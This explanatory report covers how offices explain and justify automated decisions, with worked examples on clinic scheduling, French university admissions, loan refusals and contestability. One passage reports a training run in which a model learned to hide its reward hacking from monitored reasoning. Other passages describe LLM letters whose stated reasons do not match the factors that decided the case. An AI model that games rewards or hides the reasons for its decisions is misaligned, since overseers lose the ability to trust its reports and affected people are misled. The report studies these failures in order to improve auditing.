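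Jølstad and Gustavsson argue that if a factor matters, it should be among the main criteria, perhaps with a small weight. If it matters so little that it should only break ties, it is unlikely to outweigh the case for giving everyone an equal chance. This counts against using the attendance forecast only to break ties, though the clinic could reply that it does not trust the forecast enough to use it more widely. They also concede that people dislike lotteries, and that asking medical staff to toss a coin for a life-saving treatment could distress them.

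*Using a lottery to resolve indeterminacy when allocating resources for drugs* considers whether lotteries might be better than "first come, first served" for rationing drugs for rare diseases. A queue probably feels less arbitrary than a lottery, but it favours people who can join early.

### French university admissions

France has tried both drawing lots and ranking applicants. Its universities were traditionally open to everyone who finished school with the *baccalauréat*. From 2009, students applied through a national platform called APB. When popular courses such as law, medicine, psychology and sport ran out of places, universities often drew lots among candidates of equal merit. In December 2017 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, found that this practice had no legal basis. As Tajouri and colleagues describe it, the ruling did not settle whether the draws were fair.

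A new platform, Parcoursup, replaced APB in 2018, and courses that had been open to all could now rank applicants. *Quotas for scholarship recipients* (2025) cites research suggesting that this led those courses to behave more like selective ones, notably by ranking students on academic level. A student who might once have lost a lottery would now learn that other applicants had ranked higher.

Many students challenge their refusals. Regional education authorities received about 23,000 appeals in 2018, 25,000 in 2019 and 23,400 in 2023. Students can also write to the university, and a single department may get 500 to 1,000 requests a year. Universities often send standard replies.

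Tajouri and colleagues use ideas from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman to explain why these replies satisfy so few people. They hold that a justification should offer reasons that the person affected can find reasonable. They distinguish four models, each of which can serve as an explanation or a justification.

| Model | As an explanation | As a justification |
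|---|---|---|
| Technical | Correctly describes how the system works | Argues that the system meets scientific and technical standards |
| Norm-oriented | Reports which laws or moral norms guided the design | Argues that the system complies with a norm, even one the designers never considered |
| Expressive | Faithfully reports the designers' motives and values | Appeals to values that the recipient shares |
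| Communicative | Uses dialogue to help the recipient understand | Uses dialogue to show that the decision is legitimate |

The technical defence of Parcoursup is that it uses the Gale–Shapley algorithm, a well-known method for matching applicants to places. The algorithm is designed to produce a stable result, in which no student and course would both prefer each other to the match they got. But it takes each course's ranking of applicants as given, so a student whom a law department ranked too low for a place could understand the matching perfectly and still not know the reason for the ranking. The platform's help service also concentrated on how the system worked, when students wanted advice on where to apply.

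The legal defence failed for a different reason. Officials say that Parcoursup complies with French and European law, but most rejected students do not dispute this. They object instead that a good student deserves a place on the course of their choice.

Under the students' principle, anyone who works hard enough should get in. No ranking can satisfy this principle when a course has more good applicants than places. One head of a psychology department acknowledged that very good candidates may be turned away for lack of room. A justification would have to start from that fact and explain why the department preferred other good students. A statement that the process was lawful does not explain this preference.

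On the expressive model, officials value an efficient match between students and places, while families complain that the process is dehumanised and that everyone hides behind the algorithm. The psychology head said that relying on grades instead of motivation was "more practical and more protective for teaching teams". The head was frank about this motive, but rejected students are unlikely to share it.

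Tajouri and colleagues think the communicative model has the most promise, but found almost no real dialogue. They also found that universities sometimes conceal the real reasons. Citing a book by Allouche and Espagnolo-Abadie, they report that the rules forbid choosing master's students by their grades, yet the director of one law programme said that students are chosen this way. Monmaster, the platform for master's courses, then records that a rejected applicant is "satisfactory" and that those admitted are "excellent". This has the form of a comparative reason, but it leaves out what the university compared. One rejected student, who wanted to become a notary, had a very respectable record and internships in the profession. She felt that the university had ignored both her experience and her plans.

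The case is stronger evidence that the replies didn't address the students' questions than that dialogue would have satisfied the students. Tajouri and colleagues judge a justification partly by whether its recipient accepts it, and some people who lose a place will reject even a good reason. They also didn't compare students who had a real conversation with students who got a standard letter.

Dialogue would also take a lot of time. If each reply took 15 minutes, a department would need 250 hours to answer 1,000 requests. It could answer many of the questions in less time by publishing its criteria and weights before students apply, and telling each rejected student that they were qualified, where they ranked and how many places there were.

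## Whether the stated reasons must be the ones that decided the case

Suppose a French law programme breaks the rules by selecting master's students by their grades, but still picks the best applicants. It then sends a rejected student a sound argument for preferring the admitted students, based on internships that nobody at the university had looked at. Someone who thinks offices owe applicants a justification could accept this letter, because a good reason supports a decision no matter who thought of it or when. But if offices owe applicants a causal explanation, the university has misled the student by presenting the argument as its reason for the decision.

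Both could be right, because they are judging different claims.

### Three claims in a refusal letter

The statement "This decision is right because..." is true if the reasons it cites are accurate, support the decision and outweigh any reasons against it. At the clinic, they must favour the patient who got the appointment over the one who didn't. An office can truthfully make such a statement using an argument it discovers a year after the decision.

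"We decided because..." is true only if the office or its software used the cited factor and that factor helped produce the result. A reason that someone thinks of only afterwards cannot make it true. The statement can be true even when the factor is a terrible reason, as in "We refused you because of your surname."

The statement "You would have been accepted if..." is true if the system would have accepted the applicant with that change. Whether it is true depends on the rule in use and, when places are scarce, on the other applicants, but not on whether the rule is good.

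Letters often combine these claims. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) reproduces a loan refusal that the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from a credit model's output. The letter tells the applicant that the estimated risk was 70%, well above the 25% limit, and that the length of the loan was the main cause. These are "we decided because" claims. The letter adds that longer loans carry more risk, which is the beginning of a justification. It then suggests asking for a loan of about 18 months to improve the chances of approval. Many applicants would take this to mean "you would have been accepted if", but the letter doesn't say whether a shorter loan would bring the estimate below 25%.

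In its second letter, the clinic told patients that it ranked them by urgency and then by waiting time. This implied that a patient with a more urgent case or a longer wait could have got an appointment. Not all three claims are true of both D and E.

| Claim | D | E |
|---|---|---|
| "This decision is right because..." | False. On urgency and then waiting time, D ranks ahead of C. | True. E is the least urgent of the five. |
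| "We decided because..." | False. The agent used a weighted score that included attendance. | False, for the same reason. |
| "You would have been accepted if..." | True, as far as it goes. A waiting score of 8 would have given D 6.9 points, enough to beat C. | Misleading. Under the stated rule E needed an urgency score of 7, but under the real one 6 was enough. |

D cannot discover any of this from the letter. Suppose C's waiting score had been 7 instead of 5. The agent would still have chosen A, B and C, D's file would have been the same, and the clinic would have sent D the same letter. But the letter would then have been true, because C would have ranked ahead of D on urgency and waiting time. D cannot tell whether the letter is true without knowing how long C had waited.

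Even with C's file, D might not be able to check the claim "we decided because". If C's waiting score were 7, the published rule and the weighted formula would pick the same three patients, so D would also need to know which method the agent had used.

### Presenting a reason as the operative one

One model can decide and another can argue for the decision without deceiving anyone. The clinic could write, "Our system ranked you fourth. We have since reviewed the ranking, and we think it is right for the following reasons." Whether or not those reasons were good, D would know they came from a later review. The clinic's second letter omits this information, and most people who read "we give appointments first to" will assume it describes how the clinic chose.

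D might rely on that assumption and expect to go ahead of any equally urgent patient who has waited less, then lose to one next week. People can use the reasons an office acts on to predict how it will treat the next case, but the office isn't committed to following a reason it composed for one letter.

Still, an insincere letter doesn't make the decision wrong. E had the weakest case under the published rule, so the clinic owes E a more honest letter but not an appointment.

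Insincere reasons can also mislead the people who supervise a system. Baum and colleagues imagine Herbert, a personnel manager whose company uses software to rank job applicants. Herbert puts April, a Black woman with excellent grades from Yale and useful work experience, among his top three, but the software leaves her out. It may be biased against her, or it may have detected a pattern that Herbert missed, for example that applicants with her combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Without the software's reasons he can't tell which, so his choice will be arbitrary either way.

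If Herbert had the reasons that decided the case, he could work out why he and the software disagreed. The software might have recorded less work experience than April has, which he could check, or it might have weighed the same facts differently, which he could think about. But if a second model produced the argument that April will probably leave soon, when the software had in fact marked her down for her race, Herbert would have a respectable reason for going along with discrimination.

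Baum and colleagues therefore want explanations to report information that contributed to the output and to leave out "confabulations". They apply "motivating reason" to software in a loose sense that doesn't require awareness, much as this report uses "operative factor". The explanation can be short, as people's accounts of their own reasons usually are, but the reasons it gives must be among those that contributed to the output.

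They also show that a true statement about what would have got an applicant accepted can fail to explain why she was rejected. In another version of the story, April's mother bribed Yale to admit her, and the software would have recommended April if her mother hadn't. Herbert still can't tell whether the software only gave April no credit for her Yale degree or also counted the bribe against her as a sign of poor character. He might agree with one of these reasons and reject the other.

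Herbert is in a better position than D because he can overrule the software. For complex models, Baum and colleagues would extract reasons from a simpler model that imitates the original, so the reasons Herbert gets may not be exactly the ones that moved April down the list.

### Knowing that a decision is right

Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, ask whether a doctor can know that an opaque system's output is correct. In their example, the system predicts a patient's risk of breast cancer returning. The doctor has evidence that the system is reliable and believes its prediction, which is true. They argue that the doctor still doesn't know it, because AI systems sometimes malfunction, the doctor has no way to check this output, and the stakes are high. From the doctor's perspective, the belief could easily have been false, so the doctor was lucky to be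 right, and knowledge is incompatible with luck. Philosophers call the requirement that a belief could not easily have been false a "safety" condition on knowledge.

If E believes the clinic's second letter, E's belief is true by the same kind of luck. E correctly thinks the refusal was right, but D received an identical letter, and the same belief would be false in D's case.

Some philosophers reply that a good track record is enough to justify believing a system's results. Others object that learning which factors decided the case wouldn't give the doctor knowledge either, since those factors may only be proxies for what makes a decision correct.

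A reviewer with all five patients' files could know that the clinic was right to refuse E without knowing how the system reached that decision. The reviewer could apply the published rule and see that E comes last, even without having heard of the weighted formula. But E can't see the files, so E has to trust the clinic's process for choosing patients and writing letters. Whether E can trust that process depends heavily on whether the letters are accurate.

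### What language models leave out

Researchers call an account of a system's output "faithful" to the extent that it matches what produced the output. Language models have a poor record on this. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) cites Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that a model's step-by-step reasoning can omit something that influenced its answer. In 2025, Anthropic reported similar omissions in models that reason at length before they answer.

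Training can make this worse. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) involving reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

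Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. A clinic could make the same mistake by penalising its agent for writing that patients were "unlikely to attend", because the agent might stop mentioning attendance but still use it to make decisions.

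Rastogi tested stated reasons by supplying the information a model had cited as missing. Small open models answered trivia questions by choosing among short profiles, then named a profile they had ruled out and what it lacked. One question was which of two films had the director who died later. A Llama model rejected a film because its profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a year of death, the model switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of about the same length didn't change the model's choice.

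The wider results were mixed. In one set of 387 questions, adding only the missing fact changed the model's choice about 3.6 times as often as adding only the irrelevant sentence. Two other sets showed no statistically reliable difference on the same comparison. The clearest finding was that an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the profile the model had criticised than when he added it to one the model hadn't mentioned. In about 32% of the rejections that named a specific gap, the profile already contained the supposedly missing information.

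Studies of credit suggest that a language model explaining another system's decision needs to be given the factors that decided it, and that even this may not be enough. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) reports that language models' guesses about which factors mattered to a credit model are generally poor matches. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) gave a language model the main factors and whether each had raised or lowered the risk. The applicant wanted to borrow $92,000, a full year's income, for a business venture. The credit model estimated a 94% chance of default, mostly because of the size of the loan. The language model attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and plans for the money, all of which had lowered the estimate, and never mentioned the size of the loan.

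This case shows that clear instructions and correct data don't guarantee a correct letter. But it is a single case, and the language model was tiny by current standards, so we can't tell from it how often such mistakes happen.

Stronger models make fewer errors of this kind, but a letter can give a true reason and still mislead. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family applying for US public housing. The rules disqualify families that have net assets above $100,000 or own a suitable home, and this family failed on both grounds. The model Gemma-4-12B, which had the rules and the application, cited only the assets. That reason was true, but the family could bring its assets below the limit, reapply and be refused again. To show the family how to qualify, the letter had to mention at least one fact the family could change for each ground for refusal.

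Arunkumar V collected 141,750 explanations from 20 models, covering food assistance, student aid, housing and several computer access systems. Of the 17,859 explanations that fully stated at least one real reason, 37% did not cite enough for the person to change the outcome. The leading commercial models did much better, citing enough in 92% to 99% of refusals that had several grounds. But with four or more independent grounds, the rate fell below 80% in six of the nine tests of commercial or reasoning models.

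Factors that no office would want to cite can affect how language models triage patients. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) had five models rate the urgency of cases on a five-level scale, using 9,346 pairs of descriptions that were based on real emergency department records and differed only in the patient's gender and first name. The most consistent model gave the two descriptions different ratings in 9.9% of pairs, and the least consistent did so in 43.8%. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman as less urgent about twice as often as the man. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the differences for four of the five. If a hospital used such a rating and cited only symptoms when it wrote to the patient, it could omit a factor that had changed the patient's place in the queue.

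### People rationalise too

Human officials don't always give the reasons that decided a case either. A loan officer may warm to a well-dressed applicant within seconds, approve the loan and sincerely cite the applicant's steady income. Some philosophers therefore see a double standard in demanding that software reveal its inner workings when people only have to give sensible reasons. They argue that the brain is largely a black box too, and that people are often wrong about their own motives. Even someone who has thought about a major decision for months will usually explain it by naming one factor and adding a few lines about why it mattered.

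These philosophers support a right to an explanation, but think AI systems should give explanations of this everyday kind. They worry that stricter demands would prevent the use of opaque systems that decide better than people do, especially in law and medicine, where better decisions would help most.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard, arguing that some situations require more transparency from algorithms than from people. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* offers one relevant difference between the two. It accepts that an expert may recognise a lesion at a glance without being able to explain how, but other clinicians can question that expert and hold them accountable in ways they cannot with software.

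The double-standard objection is convincing against anyone who wants an account of every artificial neuron, but it doesn't excuse the clinic's second letter. The clinic could have found the real rule by reading one line of arithmetic, and an official who knew that rule and cited a different one would be lying rather than rationalising.

When software makes the decision, an office can also test which factors mattered by running the same file repeatedly and changing one value each time. It can't run this test on a loan officer, who can't forget an applicant and meet them again dressed differently. It seems fair to expect more honesty about the factors that decided a case from an office that can check them so easily.

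### Tying the reasons to the decision

An office can fix its criteria and weights before it sees any applications. This stops anyone from choosing a criterion afterwards because it supports the outcome, but it doesn't guarantee that the software follows the chosen criteria and weights, as the clinic's published rule shows.

The agent therefore also needs to log what it does as it does it. D's entry would record the scores and weights the agent used, D's total and rank, and the lowest successful total. The program that writes D's letter could then work from this entry.

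Logging works well when a formula makes the decision. If a language model makes it, a log of its reasoning records only what the model wrote, and Google's training run shows that this can differ greatly from what a model does.

For such systems, a better test is to change a factor and run the case again. If an auditor raised D's waiting score, which the letter cites, from 6 to 8, D would get an appointment, and the clinic's second letter would appear to pass. The auditor would find the problem only by changing a factor the letter leaves out, such as the attendance forecast. Auditors should therefore also try the factors that an office would be embarrassed to have used, as Young and Matthews did with gender.

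An auditor who reruns a case can also wrongly conclude that a factor didn't matter. If the auditor lowered the housing applicants' assets, the agent would still refuse them because they also owned a home. The auditor would need to change both facts together. A program that checks eligibility rules can easily test all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no facts, but testing them with a large language model could take a lot of computation.

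Language models need control tests as well, since their answers can change for no good reason. In Rastogi's tests, irrelevant sentences sometimes changed a model's choice. When Young and Matthews gave Gemini-3-Flash the same cases twice, about 0.4% of its ratings changed. An auditor can compare the effect of changing a real factor with the effect of changing something irrelevant or rerunning the case unchanged. At the clinic, each rerun would also have to include all five patients, because D's result depends on the other four.

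The office can hide from the model any factor it shouldn't use at all. Hiding patients' names, ages and genders reduced the share of Gemini-3-Flash's ratings that differed within a pair from 11.7% to 0.5%. That is much better evidence that gender didn't affect a rating than the model's denial.

The letter itself needs checking too. Pratama and Tseng propose three automatic checks: the letter must cite only factors that the program supplied, state correctly whether each one raised or lowered the risk, and include the most important one. Their loan letter would have failed all three. When a letter fails, they recommend sending a fixed template instead.

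These checks compare the letter with a feature attribution, which may be a poor guide to the model. Pratama and Tseng used two attribution methods that agreed on eight of the ten most important factors overall, but the factor one method ranked first came eleventh in the other. What a checker looks for also matters. In Arunkumar V's study, language models approved nearly every explanation when asked whether the stated reasons were correct, but a strong model identified the inadequate ones when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

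An office that can't establish which factors decided a case shouldn't write "we decided because". It can still write "this decision is right because" if someone who has seen all the files has confirmed this and the letter makes clear that the reasons come from that review.

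## Which account helps a refused applicant overturn a mistake

Suppose D's file lists two appointments as missed, but the clinic had cancelled both. With a correct file, the agent would have predicted D's attendance as 7 instead of 3, and D's total would have been 4.2 + 1.8 + 0.7 = 6.7, just above C's 6.6. D would then have got the last appointment.

Supporters of justifications and of causal explanations both claim to help people in D's position. Muralidharan and Savulescu think people can rightly challenge a decision only if it doesn't meet the proper standards, so D needs to know those standards. Vredenburgh and Lazar think D also needs to know how the clinic decides.

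But an applicant can receive a clear and truthful account and still lack the evidence to challenge the decision. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes a woman whose bank refused her a loan because of "insufficient credit history and high debt-to-income ratio". She understands the refusal, but she can't tell which debts the bank counted or whether they are hers. The paper argues that applicants need access to evidence before any lawsuit, because most challenges take place in settings such as administrative appeals and workplace disputes. It uses the lack of access to explain why challenges fail, but it doesn't prove that access would make them succeed.

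### Changing the next decision or reversing the last one

Recourse means steps a person can take to get a better decision next time, assuming this one was correct. Contestability is a person's ability to show that a decision was mistaken and have it overturned. If the clinic offered D recourse, it might advise D to keep appointments more reliably, which would be useless because D has kept every one.

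*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* points out that recourse and contestability also require different information. If one more internship would have got a job applicant an interview, she can go and find an internship. She can't make herself younger, but learning that she would have got the interview if she were three years younger may give her strong evidence of discrimination.

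The office usually has little reason to mislead people about how to qualify next time. But someone who contests a decision is accusing it of a mistake, which could damage its reputation or make it legally liable, so it may prefer to withhold the evidence.

### Three ways to decide about the same person

To say what a mistaken decision is, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, compare an office's decision with two ideals. They start from a fact that the office cares about but can't observe, such as whether a borrower would repay. Call this fact y, which is 1 if she would repay and 0 if she wouldn't. The "normatively correct" decision simply matches it, where 1 means lend and 0 means refuse:

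d* = y

Since the bank can't see the future, it relies on features such as her income and debts, written x. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with those features will repay, and let τ be the lowest probability the bank will accept. The "epistemically correct" decision is the one those features support:

d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise

In practice the bank has only a model's estimate of the probability, p̂, and the features in its file, x̃, which may contain errors. Its actual decision is therefore:

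d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the bank lends only to applicants with at least an 80% chance of repaying, and 85% of people with a certain applicant's features repay. Her file wrongly includes a debt she has paid off, so the model estimates 70% and the bank refuses her. The epistemically correct decision was to lend. If she is about to lose her job and would default, the normatively correct decision was to refuse. She still has a good complaint, because the bank didn't know about the job and refused her only over a debt she didn't owe.

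"Correct" here means correct by the bank's own aims, whether or not those aims are good. Freiesleben and colleagues see this as an advantage. Most disputes never reach a court, and an office committed to its principles should reverse a decision that conflicts with them.

But the office must state its aims before anyone can look for errors, and stating them is part of justifying the system. The hospital program in Obermeyer and colleagues' study was accurate if it was meant to find expensive patients, but it made serious mistakes if it was meant to find sick ones.

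Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels of error. The table runs from the strongest grounds for overturning a decision to the weakest.

| Level | What has gone wrong | Evidence that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong about the fact the office cares about | Relevant facts that the office overlooked |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is not the one the person's true features support | Wrong data, or equally good models that disagree |
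| "Somewhere contestability" | The model decides wrongly about someone with similar features | Counterfactuals or Anchors, combined with a correct intuition |
| "Somewhere inaccuracy" | The model's probability is wrong for someone with similar features | LIME, combined with a correct intuition |

### When an explanation seems absurd

The two weakest levels concern the idea that explanations, combined with human intuitions, help people contest decisions. On this view, an applicant who learns how the model treated her case and notices that the treatment makes no sense has grounds to object. Freiesleben and colleagues trace this idea to Selbst and Barocas's *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018).

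Using a set of 1,000 German loan records, Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree, a model that sorts applicants through a series of simple questions. They then computed a counterfactual for every applicant the tree refused. One applicant had asked to borrow 1,344, and the tree would have approved the loan if the applicant had asked for slightly more, 1,382.

Almost anyone would conclude that something is wrong, since asking for 38 more should not turn a bad risk into a good one. But the model's mistake may have been approving the larger loan rather than refusing the smaller one. If it should have refused both, the applicant has no claim to the smaller loan.

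For example, suppose a bank should lend to people whose chance of repaying is above 50%, but for anyone below that, its model estimates twice the true chance. An applicant with a 20% chance gets an estimate of 40%, and the bank refuses. A similar applicant with a 26% chance gets an estimate of 52%, and the bank lends. The bank was right to refuse the first applicant, even though it treated two similar people differently for no good reason.

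LIME, which estimates whether each feature raised or lowered the result for similar cases, can reveal even less. Suppose that for people with more than a 50% chance of repaying, the model's estimate falls as their true chance rises. Someone with a 60% chance gets an estimate of 80%, and someone with a 65% chance gets 70%. LIME would correctly show this backwards pattern, but the bank still makes the right decision by lending to both people.

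A third method, Anchors, looks for conditions that nearly always settle the model's decision in similar cases. In the German data, a simpler tree refused everyone who had a poor current-account status and wanted a long loan. An applicant might reply that good savings should be enough to get a long loan. If that is true, the tree is wrong to refuse people with good savings because they have a poor current-account status and want a long loan. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that the decision about this applicant could still be right.

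Their counterexample, however, concerns someone who doesn't meet the intuitive condition. An applicant who had good savings, and could show that they were enough, would have proved the refusal wrong. But the argument would come from the savings rule, and the applicant would have learned from the anchor only which rule to look for.

The intuition these examples rely on is also often wrong. A bank can rightly treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, and very high earners may be riskier borrowers if their income is irregular. The German example is also extreme. The tree that preferred the larger loan judged 68% of applicants correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct for 70%. A better model would probably produce fewer absurdities for applicants to find.

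### Enough to reopen a case

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* sets a lower standard. It separates evidence that should overturn a decision from evidence that should trigger a review, and counts a decision as contestable if the applicant can show a serious possibility of error. The German borrower could probably meet that standard. A bank that learned its model favored the larger loan should want a person to review the application, even if that person then refused it.

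The paper also describes a case where a counterfactual can help an applicant much more. Suppose a company would have hired Kenji if he had one more year of experience, and would also have hired him if he were white. The second counterfactual shows that his race affected this decision, not just that the model makes mistakes about people like him. Freiesleben and colleagues leave out such objections because they consider only whether a decision fits the office's own aims.

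Kenji would have to receive the right counterfactual, though. A program that looks for the smallest change might choose the extra year of experience, and a company that wanted to avoid trouble would choose it. Checking race and sex separately may not be enough. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if she were a white woman or a Black man, but hire her if she were a white man. With three forbidden factors there are seven combinations to check, and with ten there are 1,023.

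### Correcting D's record

D's complaint is simpler because the file is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that if the office trusts its model, and correcting the data would change the model's decision, the office should reverse the refusal. To defend the refusal, the office would have to doubt the model it used.

To make this argument, D must discover the mistake, prove it and show that it changed the result. The clinic's first letter would help a little, because someone who has never missed an appointment would be surprised to learn that the system "predicted that you were unlikely to attend" and might ask why. The second letter doesn't mention attendance.

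A feature attribution would show D that the forecast contributed −0.42, but not the false entries in the data behind the forecast. D could likewise learn from the counterfactual that a forecast above 6 would have been enough, without learning that the clinic had recorded two missed appointments.

The best way to help a refused applicant overturn a mistake is to show them the record behind the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* makes this point with the example of Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. If the bank told her what ratio would have been low enough, she might notice that hers already was. But the bank might instead tell her about some other change that would have got her the mortgage. Showing her its figures and asking whether they are correct would be easier and more reliable.

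D could then submit the clinic's cancellation messages, and the clinic could rerun the ranking. It would need to do this before promising D anything, because correcting a mistake doesn't always change the result. If the forecast rose only to 5, D would have 6.5 points and still lose to C.

The clinic should also check C's file. If C's waiting score should have been 6 instead of 5, C would have 6.9 points and keep the appointment even after the clinic corrected D's record. A bank can normally reverse a refusal without taking a loan from somebody else, but the clinic would have to take the appointment from C to give it to D, so C has as much interest as D in an accurate ranking.

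### Equally good models that disagree

A model can be wrong about an applicant even when the data are right. Developers make many choices when they build a model, and some are arbitrary, such as the random number that starts the training. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Freiesleben and colleagues want offices to train a random sample of these models and tell applicants how far they disagree.

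Suppose 70 of 100 equally good models would refuse an applicant and 30 would approve her. If she should be refused, 30 of the models are wrong about her. If she should be approved, 70 are wrong. So a model that the office picks at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. In general:

minimum chance of error = the smaller of the share that approve and the share that refuse

This is a good reason to look at her case again, but a weak reason to reverse the refusal, since most of the models also lead to a refusal. Even an even split would show only that her result depended on an arbitrary choice of model. At the clinic, if half of the equally good forecasting models ranked D above C and half ranked C above D, that would be a better reason to hold a lottery than to give D the appointment.

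Agreement between models also does not prove that they are right. If a hospital trained 100 models to predict medical costs, all of them might give the same low score to a very sick patient who had spent little on care. The formula, which gives a minimum chance of error, would then give zero.

### Facts the model never considered

A decision can also be wrong because the file is missing something relevant, even if it is right given everything in the file. A student accused of cheating can show her professor her drafts and handwritten notes, but software that considers only a fixed list of features can't consider them. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to submit extra evidence.

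Using more facts provably never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, as long as the predictions are as good as the facts allow. That condition matters because extra information can make a model worse at predicting crime if the model has learned from arrests, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showed.

A causal explanation can help people work out which facts to submit. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* gives the hypothetical case of Yaojun, whom a hospital's model classifies as at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the model would not have done so if he weren't vegan. The pattern is usually sensible, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder, and has too much iron. Once he knows that the prediction depended on his diet, he can explain why the pattern probably doesn't apply to him.

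He can do so only because he knows a lot about iron. He also has to persuade a person, since the model can't take his diagnosis into account. If the missed appointments were real but D's daughter had since offered to drive, D would likewise have to convince someone at the clinic that her offer was worth more than three points of predicted attendance.

### Letting applicants question the system

Both papers suggest letting applicants test the model themselves by changing the inputs and seeing what happens. Kenji could then ask about race without waiting for the company to raise it. Freiesleben and colleagues would allow a limited set of such tests. They accept that this could expose business secrets, and that training extra models and reading new evidence would cost money, but they argue that if an office can't afford to let people challenge its decisions properly, perhaps it shouldn't automate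 them.

Repeated tests can also reveal information about other people. If D could try different attendance forecasts in the clinic's ranking, D would find that the result flips when the forecast is just above 6. If the clinic also told D the weights and D's own scores, D could work out that C had 6.6 points. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* therefore favours a limited number of tests, with a case worker to help people choose them. The paper compares the case worker to a doctor treating a mysterious headache. The patient knows all the relevant facts about their life, but needs the doctor to ask the right questions.

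This arrangement makes sense for high-stakes decisions. For a routine appointment, showing D the attendance record would take far less work and reveal this mistake more reliably.

### Challenging the rule

D may accept every entry in the file and still object that attendance should not count. Freiesleben and colleagues don't count such objections as contesting a decision. On their usage, a student can't contest a finding that she used AI by arguing that schools should allow AI use, or that the school accepts too high a risk of accusing innocent people.

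These are often the objections that matter most, and a causal explanation alone won't answer them. Kolářová and Schmude argue that people who want to contest a decision need to know the rationale for the system as well as how it works. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan partly because of the applicant's age. Knowing this helps the applicant understand the refusal, but doesn't show whether it was acceptable. The bank would also have to cite a policy it could defend, such as requiring borrowers to finish repaying before they retire.

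Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer developed a method for arguments of this kind in *A Framework to Contest and Justify Algorithmic Decisions* (2021). Their method lets people challenge a decision by appealing to norms, such as "more urgent patients should go first". Their interactive tool, Algocate, then generates evidence for and against the decision. Henin also worked with France's biomedicine agency on applying his research to the system that allocates donor hearts.

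Freiesleben and colleagues think it is right to build on norms and justifications, but they think the tool is hard to use. Somebody must first write every norm for the decision in formal logic and specify which arguments are stronger than others.

The clinic shows why this is difficult. One norm might put the longer-waiting of two equally urgent patients first, which favours D. Another might be to avoid empty slots, which favours C. The tool would need a way to rank these norms, and the ranking might depend on how much longer D had waited and how much likelier C was to attend. A manager who settled this for every combination would have written something close to a complete allocation rule. D could then use the tool to check whether the agent had followed that rule, but would need to go to a person if they thought the manager had ranked the norms wrongly.

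Dignum and colleagues treat a challenge as a dialogue in which each side must answer the other's last argument. The applicant can attack the data, the algorithm or the result. They might argue, for example, that the office has a fact wrong, chose the wrong norm, misapplied the right one or approved somebody in the same position. In one of the paper's examples, a bank refuses a youth loan because the applicant is over 18. The applicant replies that unemployed people under 25 also qualify. If the bank's conditions contain that exception, the applicant's argument is stronger, and the bank must find a better one or concede.

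D could use this procedure to ask why the forecast was so low, then cite the cancellation messages to answer the clinic's claim about missed appointments. An argument based on documents normally beats a bare assertion, so D should win. It is less clear how the procedure would settle a dispute over whether attendance deserves a weight of 0.1. Dignum and colleagues accept that people can dispute how strong an argument is. They also note that an automated arbitrator would need a fixed list of permitted arguments, and that people might want to challenge the list.

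### Which account exposes which error

The two accounts therefore help with different mistakes.

| Error | Example at the clinic | What a justification reveals | What a causal explanation reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | The file lists cancelled appointments as missed | Usually nothing, unless it cites the missed appointments | The error itself, if it includes the records behind the forecast |
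| Bad model | The forecast is too low for people who live far away | What the forecast is supposed to measure | That distance lowered the forecast, but not whether the forecast is accurate |
| Bad rule | Attendance counts for too much | Whether the clinic has a good reason for the weight | That attendance counts, and by how much |
| Rule misapplied | The agent uses a weighted score instead of the published rule | Which rule the agent should have followed | Which rule it did follow |

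Causal explanations have a clear advantage when the data are wrong, if they trace the decision back far enough. Neither account is enough to expose a bad model. To find one, the clinic would have to compare its forecasts with how often patients actually came, and D can't do that from one file.

When the rule itself is bad, the justification matters more, but only if it is a justification for the rule the clinic really uses. When the agent misapplies a rule, D or a reviewer needs both the justification and the causal explanation to compare what the agent did with what it should have done.

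The agent made two of these errors when it refused D, using false data and ignoring the published rule. If a reviewer simply applied that rule, D would get the appointment. But the reviewer would have no reason to look at the attendance forecast, and the two false entries would stay in D's file.

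## What refused applicants accept, and what that shows

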